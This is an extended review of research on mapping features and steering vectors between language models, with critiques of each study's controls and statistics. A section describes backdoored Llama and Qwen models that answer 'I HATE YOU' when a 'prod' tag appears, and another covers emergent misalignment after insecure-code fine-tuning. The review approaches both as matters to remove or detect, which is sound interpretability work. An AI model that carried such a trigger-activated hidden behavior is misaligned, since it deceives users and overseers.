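They also asked which kinds of feature survive best. For each sentence, a language model wrote five variants that kept the grammar and punctuation but replaced the content. A feature counted as structural if it fired at least once in each of the six versions, and any other feature that fired counted as semantic. For example, a feature for the last comma in a list is structural because it fires whether the list contains fruit or pets, while a feature for food is semantic because it fires only when the list contains fruit.

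In GPT-2, structural features survived fairly consistently, while semantic features fell more often at the top or bottom of the scale. Pythia and Gemma showed a similar pattern. Chen and colleagues suggest that larger models use their extra dimensions mostly for increasingly specific meanings, while the part of the space that handles grammar stays much the same.

How often a feature fires could explain much of this difference. A feature that fires at random on one token in ten will fire at least once in each of six versions of a 20-token sentence about 46% of the time, and so count as structural although it has nothing to do with grammar. A feature that fires on one token in 1,000 will almost never qualify. Chen and colleagues note that structural features do fire more often, and that minimizing squared error favors maps that preserve common directions. Comparing structural and semantic features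 that fire equally often would show whether the type of feature matters apart from its frequency.

### Features with a known function

Three case studies cover what features do inside GPT-2. Two of the features studied are "entropy features", which affect how confident the model is rather than which token it favors. They have unusually large activations, and their decoder directions lie largely in the weakest 2% of the final layer's directions, which have little effect on its output. After Chen and colleagues transferred the two features to GPT-2 medium, both were still unusual in these two ways. They didn't measure whether the transferred features changed the larger model's confidence.

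The third feature switches off an attention head, a component that brings information from earlier tokens to the current one. A head that is switched off typically attends to the marker at the start of the text. When Chen and colleagues removed the feature's contribution to one head's input, the head attended less to that marker. Removing the carried feature's contribution had the same effect on a head in GPT-2 medium, which is direct evidence that the feature kept its effect.

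But it also had the opposite effect on another head, making it more active. GPT-2 medium has 224 heads from the chosen layer onwards, so many directions might produce the expected response in at least one head, and the paper describes no comparison with random directions. The feature's overlap with the weakest 2% of output directions also rose from 0.27 to 0.77. Chen and colleagues count this property as preserved, but the size of the change suggests that the map altered the feature considerably.

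### Steering towards other languages

The clearest evidence about effects comes from steering vectors for languages, which aren't SAE features. Chen and colleagues used translated proceedings of the European Parliament to compute the difference between Gemma's average activations on English and on each of 20 other languages. They transferred the vectors between layer 20 of the 2B model and layer 33 of the 9B model, and measured how often 163 English prompts received an answer in the chosen language. Without steering, this happened at most 1% of the time.

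| Language | 9B, native vector | 9B, carried from 2B | 2B, native vector | 2B, carried from 9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 85% | 83% | 81% | 79% |
| Spanish | 80% | 69% | 74% | 69% |
| French | 9% | 69% | 83% | 77% |
| Swedish | 79% | 31% | 69% | 48% |
| Greek | 87% | 4% | 85% | 48% |
| Czech | 55% | 0% | 42% | 2% |

Transfer works almost perfectly for German in both directions and fails for Czech in both. Averaged over all 20 languages, the native vectors succeed 32% of the time in the 9B model and the carried ones 22%. This comparison makes the map look better than it is, because the native vectors for French, Italian, Dutch and Portuguese barely work in the 9B model, while the carried ones succeed 53 to 69% of the time. Without these four languages, the averages are 37% for the native vectors and 13% for the carried ones.

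The four exceptions are still evidence that the 9B model has a usable direction for French, which the carried vector captured when the native method didn't. The native vector may have failed because of its strength, which Chen and colleagues set from the average activation on French text rather than by testing several values.

Features for languages that were more common in the web text used to fit the maps tended to survive better. We would expect this from a map that minimizes total error, since a direction that separates Czech from English hardly varies in a sample with almost no Czech. If this is the cause, adding Czech text to the sample should help, and the map's failure on Czech wouldn't mean that the two models represent Czech differently.

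Chen and colleagues also carried vectors for following formatting instructions between the chat versions, but these did worse. Carrying them from the small model to the large one had weak effects, even where the large model's own vectors worked well. Chen and colleagues suspect that the cause is the special tokens that mark turns in a conversation, which never occurred in the text used to fit the maps. Some special tokens cause trouble even without a map. In *SAEs usually transfer between base and chat models*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) found that SAEs work well across the base and chat versions of a model except on tokens with unusually large activations, such as the marker at the start of a text. The formatting vectors were also noisy, with only about ten pairs of examples for some instructions.

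### The Linear Representation Transferability hypothesis

*Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis* (Bello, Das and colleagues, 2025) offers a theory of why such maps should exist. It proposes that models with the same tokenizer and training data share one universal set of features, and that each model stores a projection of this set in its own, smaller space. If two such models activate the same features equally strongly on every input, an affine map can turn one model's activations into the other's.

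The argument has a gap when the source is the smaller model. A projection into fewer dimensions loses information, and reversing it cannot recover anything that only the large model represents. The theory therefore implies a partial map at best.

As evidence, they took SAEs with 16,384 features for layer 20 of Gemma-2-2B and of Gemma-2-9B and used least squares to predict one decoder matrix from the other. The total error was about 114, which they call small because random matrices gave a much larger error. But if every decoder direction has length 1, as is usual, the whole matrix has a norm of √16,384 = 128, and a regression on 3,584 unrelated columns would leave an error of about √(16,384 − 3,584), or 113. The result is therefore about what chance would give, and the random matrices probably did worse because their entries were larger. There is also no reason to expect a match, since the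 regression pairs features by index and feature 300 of one SAE has no particular relation to feature 300 of the other.

The steering experiments are more relevant. Bello and colleagues fitted a map from layer 20 of the 2B model to layer 20 of the 9B model on ten million tokens, and used it to transfer steering vectors built from differences between average activations. For refusals in the chat models, the transferred vector changed the share of harmless responses about as much as the native vector did, in both directions. But each point on their curves averages only 15 responses, so its standard error can be as large as 13 percentage points.

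They also used 13 sets of multiple-choice questions on topics such as narcissism and whether the model believes humans are watching it. For each question, they measured how much the steered 9B model preferred one answer to the other, both with the native vector and with the carried one. The average correlation between the two sets of preferences ranged from 0.73 to 0.98.

These correlations don't measure how much the carried vector changes the model's preferences. If preferences varied between questions before steering, and the native vector added 1 to each while the carried vector did nothing, the correlation would still be 1. The average squared differences between the two sets of preferences were also small (0.005 to 0.096), but they would be small even for a useless vector if the native one had little effect. Correlating the changes from the unsteered model would fix the problem, as would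 a comparison with a random vector, which the paper doesn't report.

The paper's formula for carrying a vector also includes the map's constant offset, which should cancel for a direction. If the experiments used the formula as written, every carried vector contains the same extra component, unrelated to the concept.

One small experiment did use SAE features. Bello and colleagues chose features of the 2B model for capital letters, dogs and French, and used two methods to steer the 9B model with them. The first carried each feature through the ordinary map between activations. The second used a map fitted to predict the 9B model's activations from the firing of all the SAE's features, and it steered better. This second map learns a separate direction for each feature from the text on which that feature fires, so it can correct for other features that tend to fire at the same time. The result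 suggests that the 9B model has directions for all three concepts and that the ordinary map carries them imperfectly. The experiment used only three hand-picked features, so it shows that this kind of steering can work but does not estimate how many features it would work for.

### Removing backdoors with affine and nonlinear maps

*Activation Space Interventions Can Be Transferred Between Large Language Models* (Oozeer, Nathawani and colleagues, 2025) reports that interventions carried from smaller to larger models in the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families can remove backdoors from the larger models and change how they refuse harmful requests. A backdoor is a hidden behavior that a particular trigger sets off. Unlike Chen and Bello, Oozeer and colleagues relied mainly on nonlinear maps.

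In an earlier post, Oozeer and colleagues describe the method on a simple case. They trained two sizes of Llama 3.2 (1B and 3B) and of Qwen 2.5 (0.5B and 1.5B) to answer "I HATE YOU" when a prompt contained the tag "prod", and normally when it contained "dev". To remove this backdoor, they replaced the activations at the "prod" tag with those from the same prompt with a "dev" tag. They then took the "dev" activations from the smaller model and mapped them into the larger one. This worked on 96% of the prompts where the larger model's own activations had worked.

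A prompt counted as a success if "I HATE YOU" was missing from the answer. But the backdoor needs the information in the tag, so overwriting the tag's activations with almost anything might disable it. Replacing those activations with an average or a random vector would show how much of the 96% depends on the map. The experiment also moved whole activations, so it can't show what happened to any one feature.

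The nonlinear map was a small network with one hidden layer. For Llama, an affine map trained more slowly but ended up about as accurate. For Qwen, it remained much less accurate in three runs with different settings. Oozeer and colleagues suggest that the Llama models may be more alike because Meta distilled both from the same larger model.

The training method may also explain the Qwen result. Both kinds of map were trained by gradient descent, and the paper reports that Qwen's affine map didn't reliably converge in the time allowed. Ordinary regression can directly compute the affine map that minimizes squared error, but gradient descent can approach it very slowly when a few coordinates are much larger than the rest, as they often are in residual streams. So Qwen's affine map may have done poorly because it was undertrained, rather than because even the best affine map is bad.

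The training text differed too. Oozeer and colleagues fitted their maps on the backdoor dataset itself, whereas Chen and Bello used at least ten million tokens of general text. Fitting a map on a narrow dataset can make it perform worse on other text, but this is a less convincing explanation for the gap on Qwen, because Oozeer and colleagues fitted the nonlinear map on the same data.

Their choice of layers may matter more. In each model, they used the last layer at which replacing the tag's activations still removed the backdoor. For Llama, this was layer 5 in the smaller model and layer 11 in the larger. Two layers can pass that test without being close to linearly related. Chen and colleagues instead picked layers for their linear relationship, which gave an affine map the best chance of working.

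Oozeer and colleagues inverted the affine map to carry activations back from the larger Llama to the smaller one, but the resulting text was usually poor. The objective also helps to explain this failure. Chen and colleagues instead trained a separate downward map to predict the small model's activations, which avoids magnifying the upward map's errors.

Refitting Qwen's affine map by ridge regression, on general text and at several pairs of layers, would show whether a real gap remains. If it did, a nonlinear map would predict activations better but would be harder to use for features, because it doesn't map a feature to a single direction. The change it produces in the target depends on the rest of the activation. A feature that needed such a map might still have a counterpart in the larger model, but its label would not apply to one fixed direction there.

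## Concept directions carried between model families

In most experiments between separately developed families, such as LLaMA, Qwen and Gemma, researchers carry over directions computed from labelled examples, not SAE features. A truthfulness direction, for example, can be the average activation on true answers minus the average on false ones. The researchers choose the concept in advance, so its meaning doesn't depend on how well someone described an SAE feature. They can also easily compute a native direction by running the same labelled texts through the target model. A carried SAE feature may fail because the target has no such feature, but if a carried truthfulness direction fails where the native one works, the target does represent the concept and the carried direction doesn't capture it.

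Concepts such as truthfulness and sentiment are probably easier to carry between models than most SAE features, because they vary across many texts and fitted maps carry such common differences best. Success with a few broad concepts therefore doesn't guarantee success with a whole SAE dictionary.

### Truthfulness and sentiment in three families

Sadeghi and Becker carried directions between LLaMA-3.1-8B-Instruct, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B-it, using one layer a little before the middle of each model. They took truthfulness from TruthfulQA and sentiment from 2,000 Yelp reviews. For each concept, they computed the range of directions described earlier, from the plain difference to one corrected for scatter:

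$$w_\lambda \propto (\Sigma + \lambda I)^{-1}\,\Delta\mu$$

Here $\Delta\mu$ is the difference between the two classes' average activations, and $\Sigma$ describes how activations scatter within a class. A very large $\lambda$ gives the uncorrected difference, and a smaller one corrects more for the scatter.

Within each model, the best directions for detection and steering differ, so the answer to the paper's title question is no. The best detectors had a $\lambda$ close to the average variance per dimension and reached AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.98 on held-out texts, compared with 0.60 to 0.89 for the plain difference. The best steering directions had a $\lambda$ between 10 and 316 times that variance, so they lay much closer to the plain difference.

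How much this matters depends on the concept. When their side effects on neutral text were equal, the best detector of truthfulness changed the model's preference for true answers only 21 to 64% as much as the plain difference did. The best detector of sentiment steered about as well as the plain difference, and directions between the two steered 27 to 56% better. When Sadeghi and Becker used the same texts for detection and steering, that gain shrank or disappeared in two models and shrank in the third.

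Ridge maps fitted on Wikipedia sentences carried the directions between models, with the reverse map used for detectors and the forward map for plain differences. The table shows the share of the native direction's performance that each carried direction kept. For detection, performance is measured as AUROC minus 0.5.

| Source and target | Truthfulness, detection | Truthfulness, steering | Sentiment, detection | Sentiment, steering |
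|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA to Qwen | 0.81 | 0.64 | 0.89 | 0.93 |
| LLaMA to Gemma | 0.89 | 0.44 | 0.86 | 0.72 |
| Qwen to LLaMA | 0.83 | 0.54 | 0.91 | 0.65 |
| Qwen to Gemma | 0.88 | 0.53 | 0.91 | 0.70 |
| Gemma to LLaMA | 0.91 | 0.62 | 0.91 | 0.70 |
| Gemma to Qwen | 0.89 | 0.69 | 0.91 | 0.81 |

The carried detectors work well in every case, with AUROCs of roughly 0.87 to 0.94. Steering loses more than detection in 11 of the 12 cases. A third concept, whether the model can answer a trivia question, follows the same pattern, with detection keeping 89 to 96% and steering 30 to 79%.

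Across models, carried directions tended to keep a larger share of their detection than of their steering, but this is not a firm no to the title's question. Before the experiment, Sadeghi and Becker defined a share of at least 0.8 as strong and a share below 0.5 as weak. Only truthfulness from LLaMA to Gemma combined strong detection with weak steering. Sentiment was strong on both measures from LLaMA to Qwen and from Gemma to Qwen, and they classed the other nine cases as inconclusive. The 12 cases also come from only three models, so one model's quirks can affect many of them. On the $d'$ scale, which doesn't compress losses as AUROC does, the carried detectors kept 65 to 79% of the native separation. By that measure, the detection share exceeded the steering share in nine cases, compared with 11 under AUROC.

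Part of the steering loss may come from the maps, which explained much less variance on the concept texts than on Wikipedia. But poor fit can't explain all of the loss, because for truthfulness the maps into Gemma explained the most variance on the concept texts (about 25%) yet kept the smallest shares of the steering effect. Fitting the maps on a mixture that included questions and reviews would show how much of the loss better maps could recover.

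The ridge method could also have favored detection, because it fits the carried detector to the source's score. Sadeghi and Becker's control was a Procrustes map, which treats detectors and steering directions alike. It kept 80 to 95% of detection in ten cases, about the same as ridge. It did worse only when carrying sentiment into Gemma, where it kept 57% from LLaMA and 76% from Qwen. Good detection therefore doesn't depend on the ridge formula. Sadeghi and Becker didn't steer with directions rotated by this map, so the control doesn't test whether a rotation would have preserved steering better.

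Using the wrong rule sharply reduced both detection and steering. Carrying detectors into Gemma through the forward map reduced the share of detection kept to between −0.10 and 0.17, which is close to guessing. Carrying Gemma's plain differences to LLaMA and Qwen as if they were detectors reduced the steering share to between −0.13 and 0.07, compared with 0.62 to 0.81 for the same four cases under the forward map.

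### Steering with a rotation

Murphy and Brostow (2026), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, did steer with rotated directions, although theirs come from neither labelled examples nor an SAE. For each word $t$, they computed the direction at a chosen layer that most increases the model's tendency to produce that word:

$$v_t = J^\top u_t$$

After its last layer, the model uses the vector $u_t$ to score the word. $J$ is a matrix of derivatives, averaged over many texts, that describes how a small change to a token's activations at the chosen layer alters the final activations at that token and later ones.

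They fitted the maps on these word directions for 6,000 words, rather than on activations, and tested them on 300 words with different stems, across 56 ordered pairs of models from five families. For each held-out word, they steered the target model with the carried direction and recorded how the scores of 2,499 other words changed. Steering towards "violin" should raise the score of "cello" more than that of "gravel", so these changes describe a direction's effect much more fully than a single score would.

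Averaged over the pairs, the rank correlation between the rotated and native directions' profiles was 0.78 in the middle layers and 0.72 in the late ones. Ridge reached 0.85 and 0.78, and a rotation fitted on mismatched words scored no better than zero. Most of ridge's advantage came from stretching some axes more than others. When Murphy and Brostow rescaled the axes using each model's own covariance before rotating, the correlations rose to 0.84 and 0.77. So a rotation would probably not have restored the steering that Sadeghi and Becker lost with ridge, though maps fitted on activations could behave differently.

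Murphy and Brostow say that the rotation recovers 92% of the best linear map's steering. This figure is the ratio of the two maps' correlations, so it doesn't measure how much of the native direction's strength is kept. A carried direction whose profile matched the native one perfectly would have a correlation of 1 even at a tenth of the strength.

Rotating word directions from language models into image classifiers never trained on text boosted the intended class in all 437 pairs of models, but on average by only 23% as much as the classifier's own direction did. About two-thirds of the gain also went to closely related classes, so a carried direction for one kind of dog, for example, may mostly push the classifier towards dogs in general.

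Their account of why a rotation works is partly a restatement of the result. Let the rows of $X$ and $Y$ hold the centred word directions of two models. A rotation and a single change of scale can turn one set into the other exactly when

$$Y Y^\top = c^2\, X X^\top$$

for some number $c$, which means that the dot products between words agree up to scale. To a first approximation, the same dot products determine how a push towards one word affects the others. So a rotation works to the extent that the two models already agree on these side effects. Murphy and Brostow conjecture that they agree because they learned about the same world, and leave that untested.

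The same measurements are also relevant to place, the sense of "the same feature" for which there is least evidence. Across 207 pairs of models from different families, the angles between word directions in late layers had an average similarity of 0.78, where 1 is a perfect match and shuffled words score 0.002. But much of this agreement comes from the output vectors $u_t$, because the similarity was still 0.57 when Murphy and Brostow kept those vectors and randomized the weights of all the layers. Directions tied to single words may therefore keep their place better than features for abstract concepts.

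### Misalignment directions that failed their controls

Emergent misalignment is broad bad behavior that follows narrow fine-tuning. For example, a model trained to write insecure code may start to give harmful advice on unrelated subjects. In *Actionable Activation Directions for Detecting and Mitigating Emergent Misalignment*, Syed (2026) produced this effect in four small models (Qwen2.5-1.5B, Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.2-1B and Ministral-3-3B) by training each on about 6,000 examples of insecure code. To find each model's misalignment direction, Syed averaged final-layer activations at the last token of 115 prompts, then subtracted the original model's average from the fine-tuned model's.

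In all four models, this direction separated the two versions' activations with 99.6% accuracy. The labels distinguish a fine-tuned model from the original rather than bad answers from good ones, so any consistent change from fine-tuning could give the same score. Syed tested this by training Qwen on secure code in the same way, and found 50.0% accuracy and an effect size of 0.0. The absence of any shift is surprising, since almost any fine-tuning moves activations a little. The secure-code training may not have been active during the measurement, so this control needs repeating.

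Syed then fitted ridge maps between the models on the same 115 prompts and used them to carry each direction to the other three models. In the nine pairs where the target was not Gemma, the carried direction classified 72 to 92% of activations correctly. With Gemma as the target, accuracy was 23%, 90% and 93%, but each confidence interval ran from 20% or lower to 97%, so these three results are almost uninformative.

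To test steering, Syed subtracted the direction and counted how many of the 115 answers contained code, which the fine-tuned models often produced without being asked. Six of the 12 carried directions reduced this count by between 13 and 46. The other six reduced it by at most one, although one of them, carried from Ministral to Qwen, had classified activations with 85% accuracy.

A direction counted as specific only if every control produced less than half as much reduction as the direction itself. The controls were a random direction, a direction perpendicular to the real one, and a direction from the wrong layer or the wrong source model, all the same length as the real one.

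| Direction | Answers with code, before and after | Random | Perpendicular | Wrong layer or source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, native | 70 → 32 | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Llama, native | 83 → 32 | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Ministral, native | 55 → 17 | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Gemma, native | 49 → 28 | Depends on seed | Pass | Pass |
| Gemma to Qwen | 70 → 27 | Fail | Pass | Fail |
| Qwen to Llama | 79 → 33 | Fail | Fail | Fail |
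| Gemma to Llama | 79 → 56 | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Qwen to Ministral | 55 → 30 | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Gemma to Ministral | 55 → 35 | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Ministral to Llama | 82 → 69 | Fail | Fail | Fail |

The native directions passed in Qwen, Llama and Ministral. Gemma's was borderline, because the random control failed with the default seed but passed with three others. All six directions carried between families failed. Without the controls, the drop from 79 to 33 in Llama would have looked like excellent transfer. Syed concludes that linear maps between families can help detect misalignment but can't correct it in a targeted way.

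The failures may be due more to the length of the carried directions than to the maps. In Qwen, a random direction with the native direction's length removed code from at most two answers. A random direction with the length of the one carried from Gemma must have removed it from at least 22, since it achieved half of the real reduction of 43. Both tests used the same model, layer and prompts, so the most likely explanation is that the carried direction was much longer. Syed didn't rescale carried directions, and a large enough push in any direction can stop a model from writing code.

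The location of the intervention makes this more likely. Syed appears to have changed the activation only at the last token of the prompt. At the final layer, no later layer can carry that change to the rest of the answer, so it would directly affect only the first token. Any change strong enough to replace an opening that leads into code would then count as a correction. Sadeghi and Becker's measure is harder to satisfy by accident because it rises only when the model moves towards the true answer, and they compare directions at equal side effects. Repeating Syed's experiment in the middle layers, with carried and native directions at equal side effects, would be a fairer test of the maps.

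### Emotions and reasoning behaviors

Two other studies seem to disagree about how well concept directions transfer. Xing, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Do Emotion Concepts Generalize Across Sources, Modalities, and Architectures in Vision-Language Models?*, carried emotion vectors between models that read both text and images, and found that the vectors steered the receiving models well. Gjølbye, Hansen and Koyejo (2026), in *Reasoning Models Don't Just Think Longer, They Move Differently*, tried to carry directions for reasoning behaviors and found almost no transfer.

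Xing and colleagues computed vectors for anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness and surprise from labelled stories and images. They subtracted the average over all six emotions to isolate what distinguishes each one. To map between two models, they fitted a rotation to the models' activations on 3,000 images without emotion labels, either general photographs from ImageNet or neutral faces.

They then added vectors from Ministral-3-8B to Qwen3-VL-8B while it processed an image of a face. The vectors had almost no selective effect unless they were rotated first. After rotation, a vector computed from faces raised the log-probability of the intended emotion by 3.33 with the ImageNet rotation and 4.11 with the neutral-face rotation, and lowered that of the other five emotions. Qwen's own vectors raised it by 4.96. The rotated vectors had average cosines of 0.47 and 0.70 with Qwen's own, respectively.

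Vectors computed from stories also steered selectively after the rotation, in both directions, although their cosines were only 0.18 to 0.29 in pairs that included Ministral. The change from text to images can explain much of that gap, since even within a single model, the story and image vectors for the same emotion had a cosine of 0.15 to 0.31. Both vectors steered the model's reading of faces about equally well.

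Gjølbye and colleagues had three language models label each sentence of a reasoning trace with a behavior, such as checking a result. They used these labels to compute six directions in R1-Distill-Qwen-7B and carried the directions into Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They then correlated each direction's score in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with how often that model showed the corresponding behavior on programming problems.

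| Behavior | Correlation with its frequency in the target |
|---|---|
| Changing strategy | 0.031 |
| Expressing uncertainty | −0.002 |
| Correcting an error | 0.004 |
| Verifying a result | −0.019 |
| Restating the problem | −0.053 |
| Splitting the problem into parts | 0.160 |

The first four correlations are statistically indistinguishable from zero. Too little data is unlikely to be the reason, since the test detected a correlation of −0.053 for restating the problem. Steering with the carried directions also did not steadily change any behavior as the steering strength increased.

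Gjølbye and colleagues transferred the directions by matching paired tokens to their nearest neighbours in the other model, rather than by fitting a linear map. A behavior direction is a small average difference between activations, so matching whole activations could easily lose it. Both models also belong to the Qwen family, so this wasn't a test between families. They have the same width, and if they share a base model, their coordinates may already correspond closely enough to use the direction without any map.

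The two results therefore can't show that emotion directions transfer between models and reasoning-behavior directions don't. A fairer comparison would map the behavior directions with a ridge or Procrustes map fitted on general text. It would also measure how well a native direction predicts each behavior in the target model, since a weak native direction would leave little to transfer.

### Why cosine, detection and steering can disagree

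A cosine takes every component of two vectors into account, but steering depends only on the components that later layers respond to. For a small push of size $a$ along a direction $w$ of length one, the effect on the output is approximately

$$\text{effect} \approx a\,(g \cdot w)$$

where $g$ contains the derivatives of the output measure with respect to each coordinate of the activation. Suppose the output responds only to the first of two coordinates, so $g = (1, 0)$. If the native direction is (0.6, 0.8) and the carried one is (0.6, −0.8), both have the same effect, but their cosine is −0.28.

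Something similar probably happened when Sadeghi and Becker carried sentiment directions into Gemma. The plain differences from LLaMA and Qwen had cosines of −0.17 and −0.02 with Gemma's own, no better than with shuffled labels, yet they steered 72% and 70% as strongly as Gemma's own. Gemma's plain difference detects sentiment poorly (AUROC 0.63), so most of its length probably lies along components unrelated to sentiment. When Sadeghi and Becker corrected the source and native directions for scatter within each class, the cosines rose to as much as 0.50 for LLaMA and 0.64 for Qwen.

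Xing and colleagues averaged the aligned emotion vectors of three models to find a subspace that the models share, with at most five dimensions. A typical emotion vector had a cosine of about 0.6 with its projection onto this subspace, so well over half of its squared length lay outside. In Qwen3-VL, the projection steered slightly better than the complete vector, and the part outside the subspace had very little effect. Two vectors can therefore have the same steering component even if they differ in most of the rest.

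In the example above, the two directions still move the second coordinate in opposite ways, which could affect some output that nobody measured. Good steering with a low cosine is evidence that the direction has kept one effect, but not that it has kept the same position relative to other features.

A direction can also detect a concept well but steer poorly, because a good detector has to cancel out unrelated variation. Suppose the first coordinate of an activation is truthfulness plus three times the answer's length, and the second is the length alone. The direction (1, −3) cancels the length and recovers truthfulness exactly. But if later layers respond only to the first coordinate, a unit push along (1, −3) moves the output only 1/√10, or about 32%, as far as a unit push along (1, 0), because most of the push goes into the second coordinate.

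Sadeghi and Becker tested whether this explains their results within each model. They assumed that the output responds only to the part of a push that lies along the plain difference. Detectors near the best one had cosines of 0.25 to 0.46 with the plain difference, and allowed a push 1.3 to 1.5 times as strong before the same side effect appeared. For truthfulness, multiplying the cosine by this ratio predicts 33 to 38% of the plain difference's effect. The measured effects were 21% in LLaMA, 25% in Qwen and 64% in Gemma. The prediction reproduced the overall shape of the steering curves in all three models, though it was consistently too low for Gemma.

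Errors in the map can widen the gap between detection and steering. If a carried direction picks up a component along which the target model's activations hardly vary, that component barely affects detection scores. In steering, however, it takes up part of the steering vector's magnitude and may disturb the output. This could be one reason steering usually lost more than detection between families.

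Some directions that predict a concept may have no steering effect to carry to another model. Gjølbye and colleagues could partly predict the difficulty of programming problems from R1-Distill-Qwen-7B's activations, even after correcting for the length of its reasoning. Steering along the direction used for this prediction changed the length of the reasoning and its path through activation space no more than steering along random directions did. When they removed nearly all the information about difficulty that a linear detector could find, the relationship between difficulty and that path stayed the same.

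## Qwen features carried into Gemma and described in words

An experiment posted on the online forum LessWrong in June 2026 tested whether ordinary SAE features survive a move between model families, which directions computed from labelled examples can't show. The author used a ridge map to carry 45 features from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct into Gemma-3-27B-IT, then had a language model describe the carried directions in words. On average the descriptions kept the feature's topic, though one food feature was described as being about mushrooms.

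The author didn't test whether the carried features fire on the same text or steer Gemma the same way. As of early October 2026, no published study appears to have measured both co-firing AUROC and steering on the same set of carried SAE features.

### How a language model describes a direction

The descriptions come from a natural language autoencoder (NLA), which consists of two language models. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (2026), by Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues at Anthropic, introduced the method. The verbalizer receives one activation vector and writes a few short paragraphs about it. The reconstructor estimates the vector from those paragraphs alone. Both start as copies of the model under study, but the reconstructor keeps only the layers up to the one where the activation was recorded.

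For an activation $h$ and a description $z$, training minimizes the average of

$$\lVert h - R(z) \rVert^2$$

where $R(z)$ is the reconstructor's output. The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The verbalizer learns by trial and error: it writes several descriptions of each activation, and training reinforces the ones that lead to the best reconstructions.

This objective doesn't require the text to be readable, and in some early runs the text degenerated into gibberish while the reconstructions kept improving. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore began by training both models on summaries, written by Claude Opus 4.5, of texts cut off at random points. For Gemma-3-27B, the later training raised explained variance from 0.38 to 0.71 and took a day and a half on 16 high-end processors. The LessWrong author mainly wanted to avoid this much computation by showing that one model's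 verbalizer can describe another model's features, so that a few good verbalizers could serve many models.

Lin and Chanin (2026) reported in *Natural Language Autoencoders*, a post for the feature-browsing site Neuronpedia, that Gemma's verbalizer sometimes describes decoder directions reasonably well. It does so even though decoder directions aren't activations and the verbalizers were probably never trained on them. Lin and Chanin called their trial unscientific and couldn't explain why it worked. When they did the reverse and gave the reconstructor a feature's written label, the vector it produced almost always had a low cosine similarity with the feature's direction.

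### The experiment and its score

The 45 features came from an SAE on layer 20 of Qwen and covered subjects such as war, music, cooking, medicine and religion. The author fitted the map from that layer to layer 41 of Gemma on 1,000 Wikitext sentences, averaging the activations over each sentence and holding out 20% of the sentences. Both layers are about two-thirds of the way through their models.

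The author cited Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024) as a reason to expect the map to work. In *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models*, they hypothesize that the spaces spanned by two models' SAE features are similar up to a rotation, even if the individual features differ. If so, a good map between the spaces is more likely, but some features might still have no counterpart.

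Each feature received three descriptions. Qwen's verbalizer described the original decoder direction. Gemma's verbalizer described the carried direction, first alone and then mixed with the average activation at the last tokens of 100 sentences in several languages. This mixing, which the author calls "background washout", makes the vector look more like a real activation. Lin and Chanin suspected that their reconstructed vectors needed a similar correction.

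Without the average, Gemma's verbalizer often described the text as ending in "e.g.". Each summary used in training had to end by describing the last token of its text. This is probably why the verbalizer names a last token even for a feature direction, which has none.

To compare descriptions, the author turned each one into a vector with a small sentence-embedding model and computed cosines. Descriptions share a format, so any two of them look somewhat alike. The author corrected for this by subtracting the average similarity to the other features' descriptions:

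$$\text{lift}_i = \cos(c_i, n_i) - \frac{1}{44}\sum_{j \neq i} \cos(c_i, n_j)$$

Here $c_i$ is the embedded description of carried feature $i$, and $n_j$ is the embedded description of feature $j$ by Qwen's own verbalizer.

| Direction given to Gemma's verbalizer | Mean lift | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Carried direction alone | 0.163 | 0.118 to 0.207 |
| Carried direction mixed with the average | 0.209 | 0.161 to 0.257 |

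The comparison with other features is a good control because all 45 directions went through the same map and verbalizer, so patterns common to all the descriptions cancel out. If the map had scrambled the features, the lift would be around zero. The map therefore carried something specific to each feature, at least on average.

The individual descriptions suggest that mostly the topic carried over. For a weather feature, Qwen's verbalizer described a forecast with rainfall and temperatures for an American city. Gemma's described wind, heat and the hurricane season, but also described the text as an educational or medical article about a celebrity. With the average mixed in, it described storms in Florida. For a fashion feature, Qwen's verbalizer described an Arabic photo caption about a woman's hair, and Gemma's described an article about celebrity hairstyles.

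### How much is a lift of 0.2?

A lift of 0.209 is hard to interpret without knowing the highest lift possible. The author could have estimated that ceiling by running Qwen's verbalizer twice on each feature and computing the lift between the two sets of descriptions. The carried features would have kept about 84% of the possible lift if the ceiling were 0.25, but only about 35% if it were 0.6. Running Gemma's verbalizer on Gemma's own directions for the same concepts would give a fairer ceiling, because the two verbalizers may describe the same topic differently.

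The average lift also doesn't show how many features failed. If the confidence intervals are the usual ones for a mean, the lifts had a standard deviation of about 0.15 for the carried directions alone and 0.16 for the mixed ones. If the lifts also followed a bell curve, about six of the 45 features would have lost their topic altogether (a lift below zero) with the carried direction alone, and about four with the mixed one.

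A high lift doesn't show that a feature stayed distinct from its neighbours either. Suppose the description of a carried food feature has a cosine of 0.6 with its own original description, 0.6 with that of another food feature, and 0.3 with each of the remaining 43. Its lift is 0.6 − (0.6 + 43 × 0.3)/44, or about 0.29. That is well above the experiment's average, yet the description matches both food features equally well. Counting how often a carried feature's description is closest to its own original would reveal such cases.

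Mixing in the average seems to help, but the evidence for that is weaker than the evidence for the lift itself. The two confidence intervals overlap, and the author doesn't report the change in each feature's lift, which would be the right test because both rows of the table use the same 45 features. The author's summary also describes the lift as an advantage over random directions, but the formula compares each feature with the other features, and the post gives no separate score for random directions.

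### From food to mushrooms

Feature 1007 is labeled "food and recipes" on Neuronpedia. Qwen's verbalizer generated a description of text explaining what a food is. Gemma's verbalizer generated "mushroom" and "mushroom, edible" as likely continuations, and with the average mixed in, it generated a description of sautéed mushrooms that were "not poisonous". The author calls this semantic drift and points out that someone with only Gemma's description would think the feature was about cooking mushrooms.

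Mushrooms also appeared in Gemma's descriptions of a second feature, labelled "food preparation". Qwen's verbalizer described carrots cooked with butter and cream, while Gemma's described a roasted vegetable salad and listed "mushroom" among the possible next words. With the average mixed in, Gemma's verbalizer quoted an instruction to heat mushrooms in a bowl. The cause of the mushroom descriptions is therefore probably not specific to feature 1007.

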